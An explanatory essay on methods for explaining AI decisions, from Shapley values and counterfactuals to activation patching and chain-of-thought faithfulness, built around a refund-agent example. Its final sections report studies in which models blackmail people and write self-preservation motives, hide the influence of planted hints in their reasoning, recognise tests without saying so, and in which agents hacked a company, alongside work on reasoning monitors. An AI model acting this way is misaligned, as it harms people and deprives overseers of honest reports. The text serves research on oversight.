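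These values divide up a difference from a reference, but they don't predict the effect of a repair. Correcting the policy for this customer would raise the chance of approval by 20 points, not 35. The values also depend on the reference. Suppose the search has been returning the outdated policy to everyone for weeks, and the shop uses a typical recent request as its reference. Both requests then have the outdated policy, so the policy gets a value of zero, even though it still lowers this customer's chance of approval, and the size of the purchase gets the whole remaining drop of 10 points.

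LIME, another popular method, makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. Its numbers describe the linear model, so they depend on how LIME alters the copies and measures closeness.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proved that SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions people use them to answer, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output. For a definite question like this, testing the model directly on altered inputs can give a better answer.

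### Attribution and traces for agents

An agent's run has many inputs and outputs, so it is less clear what attribution should explain. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared attribution with diagnosis from traces, or agent logs.

One study first examined ordinary classifiers that sort job adverts into IT and non-IT. After slight changes to the data, the ranking of influential words stayed much the same for a simple model, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but less so for a neural network, at 0.61. These correlations measure stability but not accuracy, since an explanation method could give the same wrong ranking every time.

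They then took 50 runs of an agent on τ-Bench Airline, the customer service test. GPT-5 read each trace and flagged six kinds of fault without being shown whether the run had succeeded. The researchers trained a small statistical model to predict success from the flags and applied SHAP to it.

| Fault | Flagged in failed runs | Flagged in successful runs | Average size of SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
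| Acting against the user's intent | 63.2% | 41.9% | 0.473 |
| Losing track of the state | 52.6% | 19.4% | 0.422 |
| Incorrect tool call | 31.6% | 45.2% | 0.415 |
| Wrong choice of tool | 26.3% | 29.0% | 0.122 |
| Missing or not recovering from errors | 68.4% | 67.7% | 0.115 |
| Departing from the plan | 21.1% | 12.9% | 0.090 |

Losing track of the state was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Runs with this fault succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it. Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that attribution can summarise what is associated with failure across many runs, but that only traces show where a particular run broke down.

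The study's design largely determined its conclusion about attribution. SHAP explained the small predictor, not the agent, and the predictor received only six yes-or-no flags for each run, so SHAP could not have identified a particular step. The evidence for traces is weaker than it looks, because nobody compared GPT-5's flags with known causes or fixed a flagged fault and reran the agent. Incorrect tool calls were more common in successful runs, so treating flags as causes would imply that these calls help. The researchers suggest that these errors were minor.

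The samples are also small. The paper reports 28 successes and 22 failures, but its percentages fit 31 and 19. With those counts, the difference in state tracking has a p-value of about 0.03, which would not be significant after correcting for testing six faults. In a second benchmark, AssistantBench, the agent succeeded in only two of 33 tasks, too few to compare with the failures.

### The smallest change that flips the decision

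Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get the result they wanted. For instance, a bank might tell an applicant that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. To find such a statement, a program looks for an altered input $x'$ that is as close as possible to the actual input $x$ and gives the desired output $y'$:

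$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The function $f$ is the model and $d$ measures the distance between inputs. The weight $\lambda$ rises until the output is close enough to $y'$.

Suppose a bank takes an applicant's income in thousands of euros, subtracts 5 for each missed payment, and lends to anyone who scores at least 40. An applicant with an income of €38,000 and one missed payment scores 33. An income of €45,000 would have been enough, and so would €40,000 with no missed payments. If a missed payment counts as much as €3,000 of income, the second change is smaller, at €5,000 compared with €7,000. If it counts as much as €10,000, the first is smaller. Wachter and colleagues divide each feature's change by how much that feature typically varies, but this doesn't tell the applicant which change is feasible, and the applicant can't undo a missed payment.

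A counterfactual explanation describes the model's decision boundary, the line between inputs that lead to different decisions, but not the steps the program took in a particular run. If the bank replaced the calculation with a table listing the decision it produces for each possible applicant, every counterfactual explanation would stay the same, even though the program would now reach its decisions differently.

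More importantly for the applicant, the explanation assumes that the recorded input is correct. Suppose she earns €50,000, but the bank's software read an old record that listed €38,000. The model would have accepted an income of €45,000, but she already earns more than that. The bank turned her down because the record was out of date, and only a log of where the figure came from would show this.

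With the refund agent, a search might show that the chance of approval jumps when the purchase is 14 days old or less. That would suggest the agent is applying a 14-day limit, but the limit could have come from the document store, the developer's instructions or the model's training. The agent also samples its actions, so the shop has to choose which probability of approval counts as a flipped decision. If the search can change any token of the prompt, the smallest change that flips the decision could be a meaningless string.

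### Editing and tracing the model's internals

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for the parts of the network that carry a piece of information to the output. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, copy an internal value from one run into the other, and measure how much the output changes.

The shop's two prompts could differ only in whether the policy allows 14 or 30 days. Let $g$ be the score for approving minus the score for escalating, and suppose it is −1.0 with the 14-day text and +1.0 with the 30-day text. Someone copies the hidden state at the position of the number, in one layer, from the 30-day run into the 14-day run, and $g$ becomes +0.5. The patch has restored

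$$\frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{14}}{g_{30} - g_{14}} = \frac{0.5 + 1.0}{1.0 + 1.0} = 75\%$$

of the difference. This shows that the copied state carries information that can change the model's preference between approving and escalating, at least for these prompts. Merely finding the number in the hidden state would show much less.

A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the patched component may have mattered in the original run even if others can compensate for it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one layer of a language model was disabled, later layers often made up for part of the loss. Results also depend on how researchers alter the prompt and measure the effect, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) showed. It recommends swapping in another realistic prompt instead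 of adding random noise, because noise can push the model into states it never normally reaches.

Even a patch taken from a realistic prompt can do this. Suppose that two internal values, $a$ and $b$, are always either 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, and that a later unit computes

$$5 \times \max(0,\; a + b - 1).$$

In every ordinary run the unit outputs 0, so it never affects the decision. If someone copies $a = 1$ into a run where $b$ is already 1, the unit outputs 5. The patch therefore makes $a$ seem to control the decision through this unit, although it doesn't do so in unedited runs.

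Makelov, Lange and Nanda found this kind of illusion in 2023 when they patched selected directions within a hidden state. Grant and colleagues showed in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025) that common interventions often move a model's internal values outside their natural range. Some of these shifts are harmless because later layers ignore them, but others activate dormant pathways like the one in the example. Investigators should therefore check whether patched values resemble those of ordinary runs before treating a patch's effect as an explanation.

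Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2025, are meant to show a whole chain of internal steps. The researchers trained a replacement for parts of the network, made of units called features that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. To build a graph for one prompt, they kept the attention pattern from the original run, added corrections wherever the replacement differed from the model, and computed how much each feature contributed to later features and to the next token.

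In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed that features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for this path because they made the change in the original model, not only in the replacement model.

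This method has limits. Without the corrections, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. The researchers reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also take attention as given, so a graph of the refund decision might show a 14-day limit leading to escalation without showing why the model attended to that limit. Each graph covers only one token, and the agent's run contains many. Since the method needs the model's weights, only the provider could use it when those weights are secret.

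### Questions to a program or simulator

Some systems have decision code simple enough to query directly. Many robots, for example, use behaviour trees, which arrange checks and actions in branches. A sequence node runs its branches from left to right until one fails, and a fallback node runs them until one succeeds.

In *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025) record a robot's behaviour tree and variables as they change. They build a causal model from the tree's structure and what developers know about the robot's surroundings. To answer a question such as "Why did you end the task instead of repeating the sequence?", their program restores the variables to their values at that moment, changes one at a time, and recomputes the decision. If no single change is enough, it tries pairs. A robot running a memory exercise might answer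 that the user's frustration was 0.8, and that it would have repeated the sequence if frustration had been 0.7 or below.

The search starts from a stored snapshot, so its answer is about a particular past moment as well as the decision boundary. A user can also trace a decision back through earlier steps by asking why a variable had the value it did.

The researchers tested this by changing one variable at the start of a simulated run and, if the behaviour changed, asking the program why. The behaviour changed in 706 of 1,800 comparisons, and the program's answer included the changed variable every time. However, some answers contained as many as 27 explanations, and the test counted an answer as correct if the variable appeared in any of them. The test also used deterministic trees and correct causal models. Love and colleagues point out that if developers leave out a link between two variables,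 the search can miss explanations that depend on it.

Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, use a solver to question a self-driving car's code about whole families of situations. In their simulated crash, the car enters a junction without right of way because another car is signalling a right turn. The other car goes straight on and they collide. This could be the behaviour of a reasonable car that relied on the signal, an impatient car that ignored the risk, or a pathological car that looks for chances to crash. The reasonable and the pathological car could even give the same explanation in words, that driving on seemed safe and would bring them closer to their goal. Two questions tell the three apart:

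| Type of car | Could a different turn signal have made it stay where it was? | If it had arrived first and the other car wasn't signalling, would it have waited? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Yes | No |
| Impatient | No | No |
| Pathological | No | Yes, to lure the other car into its path |

The first is a "might" question, which asks whether the car would make a given decision in at least one of the situations described. A "would" question asks whether it would do so in all of them. The tool translates the program into a logical formula $\Pi$. For a "would" question, it asks a solver whether

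$$(\varphi \land \neg F \land \Pi) \Rightarrow \beta$$

always holds. Here $\varphi$ describes the situations, $F$ is the one that actually occurred, and $\beta$ is the decision in question. An investigator could replace the other car's logged position of 1.376 with any value from 1.0 to 1.5, and the answer would cover every number in that range that the computer can represent. If the statement fails, the solver returns a situation in which the car decides differently.

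Within the chosen range this is a proof, which attribution and patching can't provide, and it covers the complete program. Judson and colleagues describe a medical case in which a model was correct but the surrounding code used it wrongly, an error that an explanation of the model alone would not reveal. But a person has to choose the moment and the situations, and the proof covers only what the car would decide, not how other drivers would respond. Solvers also need a lot of computing power even for modest programs, so this approach is more practical for the software around a language model than for the model itself.

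When the code is too complex for a solver, a simulator can show what would happen if something changed. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, in which a language model queries a traffic simulator. The model can remove or add a vehicle, change what a vehicle does, or look up what a vehicle was doing at a given time. It writes an explanation after at most ten rounds.

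In one scenario, a car changes lanes to the left after another car cuts in ahead of it and slows down. When AXIS removed the other car in simulation, the first car stayed in its lane. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 generated the incorrect explanation that the other car's move had created space for the lane change.

Across ten scenarios, AXIS raised the correctness scores of all five language models tested, with gains from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.64 for o4-mini on a scale of 1 to 5. But another language model did the scoring, and for AXIS the researchers reported only the round with the best scores for correctness and preference. This favours AXIS because the comparison models had only one attempt. For three of the five models, the explanations made the scoring model worse at predicting a car's next action.

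AXIS worked less well when another driver behaved irrationally or a building hid a vehicle. The language models rarely tested irrational behaviour, apparently because they treated all drivers as sensible. AXIS's explanations also depend on the simulated drivers behaving like the real ones, whereas the solver works on the car's own code.

### What an agent expected to happen

People often explain an action by saying what they hoped it would achieve. Many reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards, learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, the total reward the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, proved that what the agent expected its action to lead to can't in general be recovered from these values afterwards.

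In their example, an agent starts at $s_0$ and can go up to $s_1$ or down to $s_2$. From $s_1$, going up again earns 2 and going down earns 1. From $s_2$, going down earns 2 and going up earns 1. The agent can earn at most 2 whichever way it goes first, so a value of 2 at the start doesn't show whether it expects to go up twice or down twice. The halving machine has a similar ambiguity about the past, because different pasts lead to the same state.

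The proof assumes that an investigator has only the values. An investigator who also has the environment could run the agent forward to see what it does now, but this may differ from what the agent learned to expect if its training was poor or its surroundings have changed.

The remedy is to record the expectations during learning. Alongside $Q$, Yau and colleagues keep a belief map $\mathbf{H}(s,a)$, which holds the expected number of future visits to each combination of state and action. When the agent updates its value, it updates the map in the same way:

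$$\mathbf{H}(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbf{H}(s,a) + \alpha\bigl(\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\,\mathbf{H}(s',a^*) - \mathbf{H}(s,a)\bigr)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ counts the current visit, and $\gamma$ gives later visits less weight. The next state is $s'$, and $a^*$ is the action the agent values most there. In the example, the map for going up contains one visit to "up from $s_0$" and one to "up from $s_1$". Multiplying each visit by its reward and adding the results gives $0 + 2 = 2$, the value of going up. The map for going down also gives 2 but contains different visits, so we can now tell the two futures apart.

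If both the values and the map start at zero, they agree in this way after every update. The guarantee doesn't extend to deep Q-learning, which uses neural networks that start from random weights, though Yau and colleagues found that the maps were still informative there. In blackjack, they compared a well-trained agent with one trained on a small, fixed set of games. The second agent's map showed that it tended to stop drawing cards early because it overestimated how often another card would take it over 21. Keeping this record adds little overhead during training, but adding it afterwards requires training the agent again.

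### Whether a simplified account can be true

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that such explanations shouldn't be used for decisions about bail, medicine or credit. An explanation that agreed with the model in every case would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original, so the explanation must be wrong in some cases. If a simple explanation matches 90% of a model's decisions, people in the other 10% get a false explanation and can't tell. Rudin recommends using models that people can follow instead, and argues that these are often just as accurate on data with meaningful features, such as a credit record.

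Disagreement between methods adds to the problem. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found that popular methods often rank features differently for the same decision, and that practitioners had no principled way of choosing between them. Some disagreements are only apparent, because the methods answer different questions. In the refund example, the outdated policy accounts for a drop of 35 points according to the Shapley calculation and 20 according to a direct swap, and both figures are correct. But a customer who receives one number without the question it answers can't know this, and a company could choose whichever number suits it.

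Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) defends simplified explanations. A driver can truthfully say that an engine stalled because they forgot to press the clutch, even though this omits nearly all the physics. Engineers can likewise use Newton's laws to explain why a bridge would collapse. On this view, a good explanation identifies where an intervention would change the outcome. An applicant who learns that more experience in the service industry would have moved them up a recruitment ranking has a true and useful explanation, even without knowing the algorithm's internal steps. Omitting details does harm only when they would change which intervention works.

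This answers the claim that every simplification is false, but Rudin's practical worry remains, because the person affected usually can't tell whether an omitted detail mattered. The company often can, by making the suggested change and running the system again to see whether the decision is different. An explanation that passes this test is right about the effect of that change, though it may still be wrong about why the change has that effect.

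Rudin's alternative can also be used for just part of a system. No simple model can do everything a language model does, but the shop doesn't need a language model to compare 28 with 30. If ordinary code checked the deadline and the agent only talked to the customer, the code could log the rule, the limit and the result, and nobody would need to infer them.

### What European law gives the person affected

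The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When it allows such decisions, the person affected can usually demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found that she couldn't afford it. The firm behind the assessment told her little more than that it had given certain data about her equal weight. The information she received contradicted the refusal, because it suggested that her credit was very good.

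An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the woman who was scored should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she was given for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to disclose a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer.

The CJEU held that she has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A firm that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then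 decides how much of it she may see.

A post hoc explanation based on a simplified model would presumably fail the "actually applied" test if the real system worked on different principles, even if the explanation were easy to understand. A counterfactual computed from the wrong record would also leave the person unable to contest the decision properly.

The EU AI Act's *Article 86* adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a human makes the final choice. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system in a listed area, such as credit assessment, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article excludes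 critical infrastructure systems and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The AI Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. Article 86 isn't in the sections that the July amendments postponed, so its date appears unchanged. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules, like the logging duties, don't apply yet.

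The shop's customer probably has neither right, because the agent passed the request to a person and a lost refund may not be a significant enough effect. The loan applicant has a much stronger claim, but a list of Shapley values or an attribution graph would be of little use to her on its own. The bank could instead write that it had used an income of €38,000 from its records and one missed payment, that an income of €45,000 would have been enough, and that the score alone had decided the outcome. She would then know what income she needed, and could correct the bank's figure if she actually earns €50,000.

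## What a system's own written reasoning shows

The refund agent may have written down its reasons before it escalated the case. Many current models, known as reasoning models, write out a chain of thought, which is text that works through the task, before they answer. Suppose the shop's log contains the sentence "The customer bought this 28 days ago and the limit is 14, so the request is late." This sentence seems to explain the escalation without any altered inputs, patches or solvers.

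### Part of the computation and a report on it

A system's written reasoning is part of its computation, because every later token depends on it. If someone changed "14" to "30" in the agent's reasoning and let it continue, the agent might approve the refund. People also read the reasoning as an explanation of the decision, and that explanation can be wrong. The agent might escalate most angrily written requests because of their tone, but cite the deadline each time. The log would then record the reasoning word for word, but readers would wrongly conclude that the deadline caused the escalations.

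*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways reasoning text can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra tokens for its calculation even though the words don't reflect that calculation. Or it may hide information in its choice of words. Researchers can test for hidden information by rewording the text and checking whether performance drops, but no single test detects all three kinds of unfaithfulness.

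### Hints that go unmentioned

One common test plants a hint in a question and checks whether the model mentions it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
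2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. If its answer changes to that option, the hint counts as having influenced it.
4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judges whether the reasoning acknowledges relying on the hint.

The text hints influenced 10,276 answers, and the written reasoning included an acknowledgment of the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and also varied with the hint.

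| What the hint told the model | Share of influenced answers that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question's data gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

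These figures don't show that models have become more faithful since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier score, and Young attributes this partly to more explicit hints. The result also depends on the judging method. A second method, which combined keywords with a panel of three models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and for Qwen3.5-27B the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. Young also compared only one run with the hint to one without it. Identical requests to a provider can produce different answers, so the hint may not have caused all of the changes.

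The reply that users see is even less informative than the reasoning. In a rougher count based only on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. If the shop logs only what its agent tells the customer, it could miss an influence that the agent mentioned in its reasoning.

### Opposite questions with the same answer

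Models' written reasoning can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted anything. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models pairs of questions that should have opposite answers. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it reasoned that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again answered no. It gave this wrong answer in 126 of 200 runs.

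The researchers tested 4,834 such pairs. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question could explain the difference. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13%, compared with 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

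A change of wording might also have led the models to recall different facts, which would produce the same pattern without any rationalisation. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found that the models' hidden states partly encoded the leaning before the reasoning began. Each piece of reasoning looked sensible by itself, so the problem was visible only by comparison. The shop's log contains one request and one decision, so detecting such a leaning would require running the agent on other cases.

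*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The reasoning steps usually stayed very similar even though the conclusion changed. GPT-4o was the only model tested whose reasoning changed significantly along with its answer.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Another approach is to alter the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut off the reasoning after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. If the answer halfway through already matches the final one, the second half of the reasoning probably did little to produce it. The researchers also inserted mistakes and reworded the text. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied greatly from task to task.

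This test can miss a sentence that matters because of the reasoning it leads to. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts by counting four binary digits for each base-16 digit, which would give 20. The correct answer is 19, because 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero of the first digit doesn't count. In its thirteenth sentence, the model switches to converting the number to decimal, which leads to 419,430 and then to the correct answer. The test misses that sentence because a model interrupted straight after it hasn't done the conversion yet and still can't give the right answer.

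### Resampling from a chosen sentence

Bogdan and colleagues measure a sentence's importance by letting the model finish its reasoning many times, much as Shah's method redraws an agent's decisions:

1. Keep the reasoning up to and including the sentence, let the model finish 100 times, and record the answers.
2. Remove the sentence and everything after it, and let the model write a new sentence and finish, again 100 times.
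3. From the second set, discard the runs in which the new sentence means much the same as the original.
4. Compare how often each answer occurs in the two sets.

In symbols, the importance of sentence $S_i$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\bigr],$$

where $A_{S_i}$ is the answer with the sentence, $A'_{S_i}$ the answer without it, and $T_i$ the sentence the model wrote in its place. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p\,\|\,q] = \sum_a p(a)\log_2\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero if they are identical.

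Suppose the refund agent has written "The limit is 14 days". From there it escalates 80% of the time and approves 20% of the time. If it writes something with a different meaning instead, it escalates 40% of the time and approves 60%. The importance of the sentence is

$$0.4\log_2\frac{0.4}{0.8} + 0.6\log_2\frac{0.6}{0.2} \approx 0.55 \text{ bits}.$$

The third step, the filter, is essential here. If 90 of the 100 new sentences also mention a 14-day limit in different words, the agent will escalate 76% of the time across the whole second set. Without the filter, the measured importance would be about 0.007 bits, and a decisive sentence would look irrelevant.

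Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to 20 solutions of hard mathematics problems by a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than those that recalled facts or did calculations. The researchers call the influential sentences thought anchors. Calculations may have had less influence because, once the model has chosen a plan, it does the resulting calculation in almost every run, so replacing one line changes little. When the researchers instead made the model answer immediately, the calculations looked most important. They describe the work as preliminary and say it doesn't yet deal properly with answers that several lines of reasoning would each have produced.

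### Deleting and inserting sentences

Deleting a sentence often fails because the model writes the same thing again a few lines later. Inserting one, like patching or editing the history, may put the model in a state it would hardly ever reach by itself. Resampling avoids this because the replacement is something the model could have written at that point.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of adding sentences to a model's reasoning, using scenarios in which models threaten to reveal private information, including one where they blackmail someone. The added sentences expressed doubt or ethical concerns and were meant to discourage the threats. Sentences written by hand or taken from other contexts had little effect on how often the models made threats. Sentences that the model generated itself at that point, and that the researchers selected for their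 meaning, had much larger effects and in some cases stopped the threats entirely. An investigator who pasted in a sentence and saw no change could therefore wrongly conclude that the reasoning didn't matter.

To deal with repetition, Macar and colleagues resampled until a sentence's content no longer appeared in the rest of the text. In the blackmail scenario, models wrote sentences that look like a motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the models blackmailed. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival were mostly rationalisations. But the experiment removed only the sentences, and the prompt still described the same situation, so a motive could have influenced the decision without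 appearing in the text.

They also examined how a hint affects reasoning that never mentions it. They took 40 questions where a professor's supposed opinion made a model more likely to choose a wrong answer, and for each they selected a piece of reasoning that reached this answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the hint, gave the model the question and the first few sentences of that reasoning, and had it complete the rest 100 times. The more sentences they included, the more often the model chose the wrong answer, and the rate usually rose gradually. The hint had influenced many small choices in the reasoning, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. With a hint, the models used the word "Wait" 30% less often.

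An angry email could affect the refund agent in the same way. Each sentence in the agent's reasoning about the deadline might be true and have helped cause the escalation, but the customer's tone may also have made the agent less likely to look for a newer policy.

### Judging a step by reading it

Resampling takes a lot of computation, so developers often ask another model to read the reasoning and pick out the important steps. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. They measured each step's advantage, which is the change it makes to the probability of a particular answer. In one geometry problem, a model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake, first in the problem setup and later in the coordinates of a point. The first remark didn't change its chance of reaching the correct answer, but the second led it to find a sign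 error and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

Models that read the text identified the steps that mattered better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of the best score the measurements allowed. Training a judge for the task helped a lot when the reasoning ended in a wrong answer, but much less when it ended in a right one. All the reasoning came from small Qwen models working on mathematics, so the gap may differ for other models or subjects.

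Du and colleagues also found that when a small model used its reasoning mode, 61% of its responses were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards, compared with 24% without it. They take this to mean that the model had effectively solved the problem before it began. The measurement doesn't quite establish that, because every resampled run still included a full chain of reasoning. A high chance of success at the start could also mean that almost any reasoning the model writes will reach the right answer. Testing whether the model needs the reasoning at all would require preventing it from writing any.

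### Explanations requested afterwards

Suppose a member of staff asks the agent a month later why it escalated the case. The model generates a new, plausible reply from the question and whatever record of the run the software gives it. If the record contains the 14-day policy, the reply will probably mention it, but another model that read the same record could write the same reply. In the earlier example where the agent escalated 20% of requests under either policy, a random draw decided the outcome. The agent would still give a reason, even though the conversation would contain no trace of that draw. Its reason may also change if someone asks again, which is why *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single explanation can't settle whether a model's explanations are faithful.

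A model might still be able to report something about its own processing that an outsider with the same evidence could not. Researchers call this privileged access. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for it as mixed. In one experiment, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models judged whether sentences were grammatical, and their judgements matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

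A more direct test is to add a pattern that represents some concept to a model's hidden states and ask the model whether it notices anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can describe their internal states accurately but do so inconsistently, and that they sometimes misdescribe how they carry out calculations. Some researchers have trained models to explain hidden states and found that a model explains its own better than other models can. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this advantage follows from the design of the networks and need not involve anything like introspection, because a model's hidden states are already in the format it works with, whereas another model has to learn to translate them.

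Training can make self-explanations more accurate. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained models on a fixed set of explanations while the models' behaviour drifted away from what those explanations described. The models' own explanations matched their new behaviour better than the training explanations did.

A model's explanations can help people predict what it will do, even when the model has had no special training. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports an experiment in which other models predicted a model's answers with and without its explanations. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best ones corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This is evidence about a model's general tendencies. If the refund agent often explains that it applies a 14-day limit, the shop has good reason to test it on requests from day 13 and day 15, but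 the explanation doesn't establish what happened on day 28.

### When the provider supplies only a summary

The shop may never receive the original reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists what providers offered in May 2026. OpenAI gave customers summaries of the reasoning and a count of the hidden tokens. Anthropic could return the full text, a summary written by a model, or nothing, and it returned nothing by default for some of its models.

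Providers do this because competitors could train their own models on the text, and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving the raw text only to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers, governments and independent evaluators. Several developers have already given such access to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

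A summary of the reasoning is another output that may be wrong or incomplete. If it doesn't mention the customer's angry tone, the shop can't tell whether the agent never wrote about it or the summariser left it out. The shop also can't resample from a chosen sentence, because it doesn't have the original reasoning. It can still change the policy or the customer's email and rerun the agent from the start.

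### When a task needs the written steps

Some reasoning text probably deserves more trust than these tests suggest. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much step-by-step work it can do before producing the next token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Reasoning that a model needs in this way tends to be faithful, according to work that Du and colleagues review. Unfaithful reasoning is easier to produce in tests with planted hints, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything about it.

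Reasoning text can be useful evidence without being a complete account. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, described it as a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than monitoring only actions and outputs. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitor at the time, and that OpenAI believes the monitor would probably have caught the agents.

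A sentence such as "I'll bypass the test" in a system's written reasoning is a good reason to investigate, even if other causes contributed to the action, but its absence is much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5 model was aware, at a significant rate, that it was being tested, and that it did not always put this awareness into words.

This evidence is weaker for the newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a monitor could infer less about the model's behaviour from its reasoning than it could for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because GPT-6 Astra wrote less reasoning and sometimes almost none. The gap mostly closed when its reasoning was as long as the older model's, but it remained in some tests. When the researchers added a patient's opinion to health questions, the model's answers shifted, but it justified them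 in its reasoning on grounds that seemed independent of the opinion. Its final answers, however, cited the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

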